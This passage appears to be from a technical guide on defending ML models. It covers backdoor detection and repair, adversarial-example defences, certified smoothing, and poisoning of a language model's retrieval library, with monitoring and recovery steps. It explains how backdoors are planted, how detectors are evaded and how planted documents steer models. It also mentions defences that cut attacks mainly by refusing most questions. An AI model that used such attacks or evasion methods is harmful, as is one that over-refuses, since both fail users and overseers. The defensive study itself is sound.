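| Adjustments shrink towards the end | Loses 0.78 points | Loses 0.50 points |

The repairs completed training that the first group of models had not received. Someone who saw only the poisoned WaNet model might have concluded that removing a backdoor does not make a model worse.

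A hospital that has never seen a model's training data can't train an exact copy of the model, but it can take a trusted model of the same design, apply the same repair to both and compare the changes. It should use the same amount of clean data for each, because the amount strongly affects the result. Never-poisoned models lost 3.79 points after pruning and fine-tuning when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. If the trusted model and the suspect model both lose four points, the repair is harming models in general, and the team should look for a gentler repair or more clean data.

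### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest supplier can build some backdoors that no test could find in a realistic amount of time, and gives two ways to build them.

The first backdoor uses digital signatures and works with any classifier. The supplier adds a component that reads tiny variations in the input as a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the supplier's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Someone who can read the model's code might notice the extra component, but still couldn't find an input that activates it.

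The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The supplier draws those numbers from a slightly altered distribution with a secret direction built into it. Moving an input a little in that direction changes the network's answer. Telling these numbers from ones drawn normally is as hard as solving certain mathematical problems that researchers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

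The proofs assume that the tester has limited computing power, that the underlying mathematical problems are hard, and that the attacker controls the training or its random numbers. The stronger result covers only particular kinds of simple network, not the deep networks in TrojAI. The proofs do not show that an insider who only adds false X-ray reports could create such a backdoor, but they do rule out a general test that clears every model from an untrusted supplier.

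A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed how to do this when the correct answers follow a known kind of mathematical rule. Suppose the right answer is a linear function $f$ of the input. Then for any random input $r$,

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

In a simplified version of the method, the defender runs the model on $x+r$ and $r$ instead of the suspicious input $x$, where $r$ is random, and subtracts the second output from the first. The defender repeats this with many values of $r$ and combines the results. The random shift destroys any trigger in $x$, so the combined answer is right as long as the model is accurate on most random inputs. The defender doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor.

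The method requires the true answers to have such a structure, though the paper also covers some more complicated rules. Nobody knows such a rule for telling pneumonia from healthy lungs by pixel values. For an X-ray classifier, the surest way to remove a backdoor without finding it is to train a new model from scratch on data the hospital trusts.

### Accept, repair, restrict or reject

A test result should change a team's opinion of a model only as much as the test's measured accuracy justifies. Suppose one in 100 models is poisoned, and a test matches Localize-and-Detect's results, catching 59% of poisoned models and flagging 3.3% of clean ones. If the test flags a model, the chance that it is poisoned rises from 1% to about 15%. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.4%. These figures are rough because the false-alarm rate is based on one false alarm among 30 clean models,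 but they show why a flagged model needs more investigation and why a clean result isn't enough to approve a model for dangerous work.

The team can then choose as follows:

1. **Reject** the model if a recovered trigger forces one output on most new inputs, the supplier can't explain it, and the team can get or train a replacement.
2. **Repair** it if there is strong evidence of a backdoor but no replacement, and the team has enough clean, labelled records. Afterwards, repeat both tests, try the recovered trigger again, and compare the loss of accuracy with that of a trusted model. A repaired model qualifies only for restricted use.
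3. **Restrict** it if the tests disagree, if the weakness looks natural, or if the tests find nothing but a hidden failure could do serious harm. A radiologist would then read every X-ray, including those the model calls healthy, and a bank would not let the fraud score alone approve a large payment.
4. **Accept** it for ordinary use if both tests find nothing, the team has good reason to trust the supplier, and people would notice a wrong answer in time to correct it.

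A traffic-sign recogniser that can make a car speed up on its own would not meet the last condition, however well it did in the tests. The team should write down its thresholds before testing, because it will be tempted to explain away an alarm from a model it has already paid for.

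## Protecting a model in use against altered inputs

A hospital that trains an X-ray classifier from scratch on trusted data avoids a planted backdoor, but someone can still alter an X-ray so that the finished classifier gets it wrong. To make that harder, the hospital can train the classifier on altered inputs, take a majority vote of its predictions on many noisy copies of each input, or check the input by some other means.

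### Why a small change can flip the answer

Suppose a very simple pneumonia classifier uses two measurements, each between 0 and 1: how cloudy the lower lung is ($x_1$) and how sharp the edge of the heart looks ($x_2$). It computes

$$s = 3x_1 - 4x_2$$

and reports pneumonia if $s$ is above zero. For a patient with $x_1 = 0.60$ and $x_2 = 0.40$, the score is 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, so the classifier reports pneumonia. An attacker lowers $x_1$ by 0.03 and raises $x_2$ by 0.03. The score becomes 1.71 − 1.72 = −0.01, and the classifier reports a healthy patient. Both changes were small, but they pushed the score in the same direction.

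For a linear classifier like this one, the shortest change that reaches the boundary between the two answers has length $|s|/\|w\|$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. Here that length is $0.2/\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 0.04$, so no shorter change can alter the answer.

With more features, the attacker has more small changes to add up. If every feature can change by up to $\epsilon$, the score can move by as much as

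$$\epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

If a linear model gives each of 10,000 pixels a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every pixel by $\epsilon = 0.03$ in the harmful direction moves the score by 3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues could fool networks with calculated changes much smaller than the random noise those networks often withstood.

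For small changes to its input, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model, with its gradient in place of the weights. An attacker who has the model file can compute the gradient, and one who can only submit inputs can estimate it from the model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Researchers still disagree about why trained networks are so sensitive to tiny changes in their inputs. According to an influential account from 2019, networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that the sensitivity arises because a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and an attacker can disturb one by slightly changing many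 unrelated ones.

The two accounts may describe the same thing. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that training against altered inputs makes a network drop the features that interfere most with others. On artificial data, where the researchers had chosen which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those. If this also holds for real images, such training should reduce accuracy somewhat, because the dropped features were useful on ordinary inputs.

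### Training on altered inputs

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the records as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each record that an attacker could make within a set limit:

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{S}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to record $i$, and the condition under "max" means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. In practice, the computer alternates between attacking the model and correcting it:

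1. Take a batch of images and make a small random change to each.
2. Move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any pixel that has gone past the limit.
3. Repeat step 2 several times.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels.

With ten rounds of step 2, training takes about 11 times as much computation as usual. The search in steps 2 and 3 finds a harmful change but not necessarily the worst one, so there is no proof that the finished model can withstand the worst change.

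RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, to test how well models classify altered pictures. A picture counts as correct only if the model gets it right under all four attacks. In the main test, on CIFAR-10, the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary network that was 94.8% accurate on clean pictures got none right under attack.

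*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the accuracy of adversarially trained models under attack rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, and that extra computing power helps less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a model that reached 73.7% and predicts a ceiling below 100%. Part of the reason is that an attack can sometimes change what a picture shows even when it alters each pixel value by at most 8 levels, and people also misread many of the altered pictures that the paper's best model got wrong.

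In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from the leaderboard with undefended ones. The table gives the most robust model for each image dataset. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

| Pictures | Largest change per colour value | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy of the best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
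| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so there may be better ones by now. The last column also exaggerates how much clean accuracy is lost to the defence, because the best undefended models often have different designs. For the defended models that Bunzel could match with an undefended model of exactly the same design, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

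If a defence lowered the accuracy of a hospital's X-ray classifier on unaltered images by 8 percentage points, the classifier would get 800 more X-rays wrong in every 10,000, even if nobody attacked it. The hospital would do better to keep altered images away from the classifier. For example, the scanner could digitally sign each X-ray, so that the classifier's software rejects any altered copy. A carmaker can't protect its cars this way, because anyone can put a sticker on a road sign before the car's camera records it.

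### A guarantee from noise and voting

Randomised smoothing gives a proof for each input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to do it with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the input, say 10,000.
2. Add separate random noise to every pixel of every copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
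3. Classify all the copies and return the most common answer.
4. Use the vote to estimate the probability $p$ that the classifier gives that answer on a noisy copy. To be safe, use a value that the true probability almost certainly exceeds.
5. If $p$ is above one half, compute the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of the distribution lies. No change to the input shorter than $R$ can alter the result of the vote. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, so $R$ is about 1.16.

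The proof works because the noisy copies of an altered image overlap heavily with the noisy copies of the original. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier would lose the most votes when an attacker shifts the image by a distance $d$. It turns out to be a linear one whose boundary lies straight across the attacker's path. Even for that classifier, the probability of the leading answer falls only to

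$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers it from 99% to 91%, and a shift of 1.0 lowers it to 63%. It reaches 50% at a shift of 1.16, where the guarantee ends. Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ and $\sigma$ alone.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies agree, the safe estimate of $p$ is about 0.9865, and the radius is 1.11. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 1.6, because 10,000 copies can't show that the probability is exactly 1. (Both figures allow a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high.)

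More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested classifiers that first use an image-generating model to remove some of the noise. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, which is the share of test pictures that the vote classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the one stated.

| Noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
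|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| $\sigma = 1.0$ | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each picture | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

In the last row, a second smoothed model picks the noise level. This method certifies some pictures at a radius of 2.0, but at radii up to 1.5 it does slightly worse than a fixed noise level of 0.5. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of pictures at a radius of 1.0, so results have improved considerably since then.

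Sun and colleagues took about 14 seconds to certify one small CIFAR-10 image using 10,000 copies on a single graphics processor. That delay could be acceptable for a hospital X-ray but not for a moving car. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a version that is almost ten times faster, which is still too slow for a moving car if the 14-second baseline applies.

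*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing's guarantee is too weak for security-critical uses because it is only probable, with up to about 0.1% of inputs wrongly certified. For most users this is a minor problem compared with ordinary errors, since even the best model in the table misclassifies a quarter of unaltered pictures.

### What a radius of 1.16 covers

The radius is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of length 1.16 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white. Spread evenly over a greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each pixel by about 1.3 levels out of 255. A doctor wouldn't notice that, but an attacker could easily make larger changes. Changing every pixel by 4 levels gives a length of 3.5. A sticker that covers 40 by 40 pixels and changes each by 100 levels gives about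 16, which is far outside the guarantee. Adversarial training with a limit of 8 levels per pixel isn't designed for stickers either.

The number means very little for a card payment. A payment record mixes amounts, times, countries and types of shop, and the distance between two payments depends on the units used. Raising a $40 payment to $41 is a change of 1 in dollars and 100 in cents. Adding noise to a field that is 1 for a foreign payment and 0 for a domestic one might give 0.37, a value no real payment could have. Vassilev and colleagues note a similar problem with network traffic, where attack methods developed for images produce inputs that can't exist.

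The thief also has no reason to keep the change small, because a fraudulent payment only has to go through, whereas an altered X-ray has to look like the original to a radiologist. Buying gift cards at a supermarket instead of a laptop at an electronics shop changes almost every field in the payment record and may cost the thief nothing. A useful guarantee for a bank would be based on which changes the thief can afford rather than on the numerical distance between two payment records.

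### Input checks and independent sensors

Some checks on inputs need no machine learning. Software can reject an X-ray with the wrong dimensions, a payment from a shop that doesn't exist, or a card used in two distant cities within minutes. Other checks use the model itself. For example, the software can classify an image, reduce its number of grey levels, classify it again and raise an alarm if the answer changes, since rounding the grey values may remove the effect of a finely calculated alteration.

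Simple checks are worth having because real attackers often use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fake login pages that sent 4,600 doubtful pages to human analysts. Researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among those pages. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none appeared to have calculated the changes. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs. According to US prosecutors, one man got past the checks by wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

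Checks based on the image have often failed against skilled attackers. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and later work showed that detecting such inputs is about as hard as classifying them correctly.

A second source of information can help if the attacker can't alter it. A car can compare the speed limit its camera reads from a sign with the limit on a stored map. Suppose a sticker fools the camera 30% of the time and the map is wrong at 2% of signs. If the two errors are unrelated, both sources are wrong 0.6% of the time, and even then the two limits may differ, which would reveal an error. Two networks that read the same camera image offer much less protection, because a transfer attack may fool both. Some experiments have found that models combining several kinds of data resist attacks better, but in others the attackers altered every kind at once.

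The carmaker also has to decide what the car does when the sources conflict. Obeying the lower limit protects against a stop sign disguised as a speed-limit sign. But it lets a prankster slow traffic with a fake sign, and the map won't show roadworks signs put up the same day.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

As with filters for training data, an attacker who knows about a detector can design an attack that evades it. The attacker adds one term to the formula used in the earlier search, and then looks for a change that both makes the classifier wrong and keeps the detector's alarm score low.

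Other defences seem to work because they break the attack used to test them. Rounding pixel values, for instance, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows the gradient fails. An attacker can still find the model's weaknesses by using a smooth approximation of the rounding step. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) shows how much the choice of attack matters. A face-recognition network trained with a privacy defence got 88.8% of pictures right under one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which uses only queries, but none right under all four.

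Published defences often fail this way. In a 2020 version of the RobustBench leaderboard, four models with defences scored below 2% under attack. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when AutoAttack's designers retested more than 50 defended models, most turned out to be over 10 points less robust than reported. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences by designing a separate attack for each. A standard test such as AutoAttack is therefore only a minimum, especially for a system with its own detectors. A team can go further as follows:

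1. Attack the whole system, and count a success only if the answer is wrong and no check raises an alarm.
2. Replace any step that hides the gradient with a smooth approximation.
3. If the defence uses random numbers, average the gradient over many runs.
4. Try query-only attacks and transfer attacks as well.
5. Increase the allowed change until the attack always succeeds. If it never does, the test is probably faulty.

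A valid certificate needs no such test within its radius. Outside the radius, it offers no protection that a team can rely on.

### Planted documents in retrieval systems

Retrieved documents are part of a language model's input, so someone who can add a page to a hospital's library of guidelines can alter the model's input for every question that retrieves the page. In the usual attack, the planted page opens with the expected question, so that the search software ranks it highly, and then states a false answer in an authoritative tone, without any hidden instruction to the model.

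Planting a document in the library a model searches differs from poisoning its training data because the model's parameters stay the same. The document takes effect as soon as the search software indexes it and stops having an effect when someone deletes it, whereas a backdoor remains in the model after the poisoned records are deleted. Robust training and tests for backdoors don't help, because the model itself hasn't been altered. The attacker may need only a few documents, but they affect only the questions that retrieve them. If the hospital later trains a model on its library, the same documents will also poison the training data.

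Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, describe a filter that sits between the search software and the language model:

1. A second model, different from the one behind the search, computes a representation of each retrieved document. The filter sorts the documents into three groups and keeps the largest.
2. It drops any document whose opening closely repeats the question.
3. If the first two checks disagree, a language model answers the question from its own knowledge, and the filter drops documents that clearly contradict that answer.

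Munir and colleagues tested the filter with GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, on 100 questions from the public Natural Questions collection, with 50 documents retrieved for each. A single planted document never succeeded, and two succeeded 47% of the time. Five succeeded 66% of the time without the filter and 8% with it. In the main experiment, also with five documents, the figures were 67% and 3%. Munir and colleagues attribute such differences to noise in small samples. With the filter, the share of correct answers rose from 33% to 74%, close to the 76% without any attack.

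The results were worse when the attacker knew more. The last column shows what happened when the third check ran on every question.

| Attack with five planted documents | No filter | First two checks | All three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question repeated | 67% | 3% | 9% |
| Question reworded to avoid the second check | 45% | 32% | 15% |
| Opening calculated from the search model itself | About 74% | 53% | 28% |

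The third check takes 16 to 19 seconds per question, and it did harm against the simplest attack because it discarded some genuine documents. It also works only if the language model can already answer the question correctly, so it can't judge a guideline published last week. When the search returned only five documents, too few to sort into reliable groups, the filter failed almost completely and attacks succeeded 85–93% of the time. Munir and colleagues haven't yet tested the filter against attackers who know which second model it uses.

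A low attack success rate can also mean that the system has stopped answering. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes attacks on an assistant for UK building regulations, where a wrong figure could lead to an escape stair that is too narrow. Planting five passages per question succeeded on 33 of 150 questions. Defences that checked each answer against its cited evidence cut the success rate, but only by refusing 69–80% of the questions under attack. They also lowered accuracy on the clean library by up to 74 points. A team that tests such a defence should report the refusal rate and accuracy on the clean library alongside the attack success rate.

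Admitting only passages from registered documents worked better in those tests, with no measurable loss of accuracy. A hospital could do the same with a signed list of approved guidelines. But the filter covered only passages, and the assistant also drew on summaries that its software had written from all the documents and stored without recording their origin. In a later test, the wording of an unregistered amendment still reached the model through those summaries for 14 of 16 questions. That amendment was genuine, but planted text could reach the model the same way, so the hospital would need to apply its list before the software indexes anything.

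## Monitoring a model in use and recovering from manipulation

If a backdoor or a planted guideline gets past every check, staff can discover it only from how the model behaves in use. They need records from before anyone suspected a problem, both to notice the change and to work out whom it harmed. The table lists what a hospital and a bank should store for every prediction from the first day of use.

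| Item | Chest X-ray classifier | Card-fraud scorer | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Hash of the X-ray and its place in the archive | Payment details exactly as the model received them | Running other versions on the same inputs |
| Output | Probability of each finding | Score, and whether the bank approved, held or refused the payment | Listing the wrong decisions |
| Model version | Hash of the model file | Hash of the model file | Dating the change in behaviour |
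| Data version | Signed manifest of the training set | Signed daily batches used in training | Finding the records behind the change |
| Later outcome | Radiologist's report, biopsy or later diagnosis, with its date | Customer's dispute or confirmation, with its date | Measuring the real error rate |

A car can't upload every image its camera takes. The carmaker could log each sign the car recognises, along with the model version, and keep the image only when the sign differs from the stored map or the driver overrides the car.

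### Telling manipulation from ordinary change

A model's behaviour also changes without manipulation, for example when shoppers buy different things in December or a new scanner produces slightly different X-rays. Engineers call this drift. Poisoning through feedback can look the same, because it also reaches the model as a batch of new records at the next retraining. Abtahi and colleagues point out that if a poisoned classifier misses disease in one group of patients, staff may attribute the errors to known inequalities in health care.

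When a model's outputs change, running its old and new versions on both old and new inputs narrows down the cause. For example, if a bank retrains its payment-scoring model on 1 June and then approves 97% of payments at gift-card shops, up from 90% in May, it can run both versions on payments from May and June.

| Share approved | May payments | June payments |
|---|---|---|
| May model | 90% | 91% |
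| June model | 96% | 97% |

The May model approves nearly the same share of payments in both months, so a change in the payments explains about one percentage point of the rise and the new model about six. If the May model had also approved 97% of June's payments, the bank would look for new shopping habits, or for thieves who had learned to make their payments look ordinary.

This comparison can't show whether anyone meant harm. The June model may have learned, correctly, that gift-card shops now check their customers better. To find out, the bank has to trace which records changed the model. Small attacks also don't show up in averages, since a backdoor that a gang uses for 20 payments in a million barely changes these figures.

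### Disagreement between models as an alarm

A hospital can run several independently built models on the same X-ray and look into cases where they disagree. Abtahi and colleagues propose this under the name MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity). For a pneumonia classifier, they suggest comparing the current version with the previous two and with other vendors' models.

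Even on expert panels, radiologists disagree on 3–5% of cases, according to Abtahi and colleagues. The hospital therefore first measures its usual rate of disagreement, then looks for departures from it, especially sudden rises in one group of patients.

Suppose the models normally disagree on 4% of 10,000 X-rays a month, or 400. Chance alone typically moves that figure by about $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.04 \times 0.96} \approx 20$. An attack that adds 50 disagreements raises the monthly total to 450, which staff might dismiss as a bad month. If all 50 come from a group of 500 patients, the count for that group rises from about 20 to 70, whereas chance would typically move it by about 4. A hospital that checks dozens of groups every month will still get some false alarms.

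The pattern of disagreement suggests the cause. If one vendor's model departs from all the others, that model is suspect. If the current models agree but differ from their earlier versions, Abtahi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine change, such as a new treatment.

That second inference fails when the models learn from the same poisoned data. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, hundreds of recruits visit clinics with scripted symptoms, and the hospital later retrains all its models on the resulting records. The new versions would then agree with each other and differ from the old ones, just as they would after a real advance in medicine. The alarm also fails when the models share a poisoned base model. Abtahi and colleagues imagine 50 to 200 institutions adapting a poisoned medical model for their own use. Models from three vendors that started from it could share one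 backdoor and give the same wrong answer. A hospital should therefore ask each vendor which base model and datasets it used before counting its product as independent.

MEDLEY is still only a proposal. Abtahi and colleagues label all its configurations unvalidated, and they haven't assessed how much computing it would need, how many alerts it would raise or what share of those alerts would be false.

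### Models that learn from their users

An attacker can manipulate a model through feedback without special access. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which an insider adds 100 to 200 biased ratings to the 1,000 to 5,000 that a hospital uses to adapt a language model, so that the model favours certain drugs. In another scenario, false feedback trains a scheduling program to favour some surgeons, and the result looks like a gain in efficiency.

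The operator can limit how many records each user contributes. If an attack needs 250 records and each account can supply 20, the attacker needs 13 accounts. A bank should apply the limit to linked cards, devices and shops as well, because a gang with stolen card numbers has many accounts.

Delaying updates gives people time to report problems. The operator holds back new records until most of their outcomes are known, then runs the retrained model in the background for some time before letting it make decisions.

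The bank should also test each new version on the same fixed set of signed records, which never enter training. Comparing a version only with the previous one can hide a slow attack. A loss of 0.3 percentage points a week looks like noise but adds up to 6 points in 20 weeks. As payment habits change, the bank can add newer test sets while keeping the old one. A fixed test won't reveal a backdoor unless it includes the trigger.

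### Steps for recovery

Once staff have good reason to suspect manipulation, they should do the following:

1. Stop all updates, and save copies of the current model, data and logs.
2. Switch to a stored version that predates the suspicious records, or to a manual process if there is no such version.
3. List the outputs that the suspect version may have got wrong, and contact anyone still at risk straight away.
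4. Find the records responsible and how they got in, and close that route.
5. Retrain without those records.
6. Test the new version on the fixed test set, on the inputs that went wrong and with any known trigger.
7. Notify everyone else affected, including institutions that share the data or the base model.

The most recent stored version may not be safe, because an attacker may have been planting records for months. The team can provisionally choose a version in step 2 and switch to an earlier one if step 4 turns up older planted records. If the team can't find the planted records, it has to use the repairs for models with no known bad records.

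### Tracing a wrong answer to training records

The direct way to measure a record's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. Doing this for each of a million records would take a million training runs, so investigators estimate the effect instead. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains the classical method, which calculates how the model would change if one record were given slightly more weight in training.

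A simpler method, TracIn, uses copies of the parameters saved during training. A training step on record $z$ moves the parameters against that record's gradient. If the gradient for a wrong answer $z'$ points in a similar direction, the same step made the wrong answer more likely. Adding up this effect over the saved copies gives

$$I(z,z')=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_t(z)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_t(z')$$

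where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $\nabla\mathcal{L}_t$ is the gradient of the loss at copy $t$. To investigate an approved theft, the bank uses that payment as $z'$ with the label the model wrongly gave it, "honest". Suppose its gradient at one copy is (2, −1). A planted gift-card purchase with gradient (1.5, −1) scores 3 + 1 = 4 before multiplying by the step size, and a supermarket payment with gradient (0.1, 0.3) scores −0.1. The bank examines the highest-scoring records first.

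These scores are leads to follow up, since they can be badly wrong. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) report in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that the classical method tends to understate the effect of removing records, especially in models with many parameters relative to their data. They also constructed poisoning attacks that fool detectors based on this method, and a corrected version of the method that catches those attacks with little extra computation. For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data.

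Poor record-keeping adds to the error. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) lists mismatches between the formula and the actual training run, such as a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), batch order or schedule of step sizes. Developers should therefore store these settings with each model version. Before blaming the top 200 records, the bank can retrain once without them and once without 200 random ones. If the thefts stop getting through only when the top 200 are removed, the bank has much stronger evidence that those records were responsible.

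### Removing the effect of known records

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data, without retraining it in full. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) timed 22 unlearning methods on image classifiers, and 17 took less than a tenth as long as retraining.

Li and colleagues also tested unlearning on poisoned models, giving each method the full list of poisoned records. When 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures carried a small patch, all but five methods removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. When the attack swapped many labels instead, some methods restored overall accuracy but left the model giving the false answers, while others removed those answers but made the model worse overall.

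Subtler attacks are harder to undo. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods, supplying each with every poisoned record and allowing up to 10% of the original training computation. No method matched retraining from scratch across the attacks. In one test, 1,250 poisoned pictures cut a classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the clean pictures raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining from scratch. But further training usually failed when the attack targeted a few chosen pictures. SCRUB, which did well in Li and colleagues' tests, failed completely against these targeted attacks.

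Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they checked on simple linear models. Poisoned records move the parameters much further than ordinary records do, so a short repair can't move them all the way back. Poisoned records also move the parameters in directions that clean records hardly affect, so more training on clean data doesn't reverse the change.

For language models, unlearning can be much faster than retraining but leave much of the attack working. *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses influence estimates to decide how strongly each example should count during unlearning. Given about 40 of 799 poisoned examples and three times as many clean ones, the method cut the attack success rate on an 8-billion-parameter model from 84% to 15%, while retraining cut it to 5%. On a larger dataset, RapidUn took 0.13 hours and retraining took 10. But RapidUn lowered the success rate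 by only 29 percentage points, compared with 96.7 for retraining, so the attack must still have worked at least two-thirds of the time.

Unlearning can also replace one wrong answer with another. A common method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on poisoned records. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) show from the loss formula in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* that each step lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises every other label's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a model gives a stop sign bearing the attacker's mark a 90% probability of being a speed limit, 8% of being a warning and 2% of being a stop sign. Gradient ascent raises the score for "warning" four times as fast as the score for "stop". The attack success rate may then fall to zero while the car still misreads the sign as a warning.

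A better test of a repair is to put the trigger on test inputs of every class, count how many the model gets right, and compare the result with a clean retrained model. Chapagain and colleagues tried this on a film-review classifier whose trigger was an unusual sentence structure. The retrained model got 79.0% of the reviews with the trigger right, and the best earlier repair got 66.9%. Their own method, which trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger, got 79.4%. It beat the best earlier repair in 30 of 45 comparisons, but in one of those 30 it was almost 32 percentage points less accurate than retraining. It also requires a good estimate of the trigger.

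Retraining can also fail if investigators miss some of the manipulated records. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data, and removing 80% of the manipulated records and retraining was not enough to remove the effect. A method called SSD, which weakens the parameters that matter most to the known bad records, removed a simple patch backdoor when only 10% of the manipulated records had been identified. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version of SSD that lowered the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

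Fully retraining an X-ray classifier or a fraud scorer is usually a small burden compared with the harm of a remaining backdoor, so unlearning makes sense mainly as a stopgap. A hospital that already splits its data among 250 voting models can remove the influence of bad records exactly, and with less computation, by retraining only the models that received them. Fifty false labels spread at random would affect about 45 of the 250 models.

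### When the truth arrives late

Suppose a gang has spent two months making small, honest-looking purchases at gift-card shops, and the bank's new scorer has learned to rate such payments as low-risk. From day 0, the gang makes 20 thefts a day with stolen cards. Customers report 10% of thefts within one week, 50% within four and 90% within eight, at a steady pace in between. After two weeks, they have reported about 30 of 280 thefts. After four weeks, they have reported 133 of 560. If the bank then retrained the scorer and treated every undisputed payment as honest, it would mislabel 427 thefts in the training data.

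A bank that keeps the previous version running in the background can act much sooner.

| Day | What the bank learns | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The new version has passed its tests | Puts it into use |
| 3 | The old version would have held about 60 gift-card payments that the new one approved | Asks the 60 cardholders whether they made them |
| 4 | Most say they didn't | Stops updates, returns to the old version and reviews gift-card payments by hand |
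| 5–7 | The log shows about 80 such payments in all | Blocks the cards, refunds the customers and looks for linked accounts |
| 8–14 | Influence estimates point to the gang's small purchases | Retrains without them and tests the result |
| 15–60 | About 90% of the thefts have led to disputes | Runs the new version in the background and checks it against the disputes before using it |

This works only if the old version is clean. If the gang had started before the bank trained that version, both versions might approve the thefts, and the bank would have to wait for customers to complain.

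A hospital may take years to learn that a cancer classifier has missed a tumour, because a patient whose X-ray is classified as clear goes home and the tumour may be found only when symptoms appear. If a backdoor makes the model miss five cancers a month and each takes two years to cause symptoms, the model will have missed about 120 before the first patient returns. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would need 6 to 12 months to notice an insider's attack on a pneumonia classifier, and 3 to 5 years to notice one on organ allocation. These figures are expert judgements, since nobody has documented such an attack.

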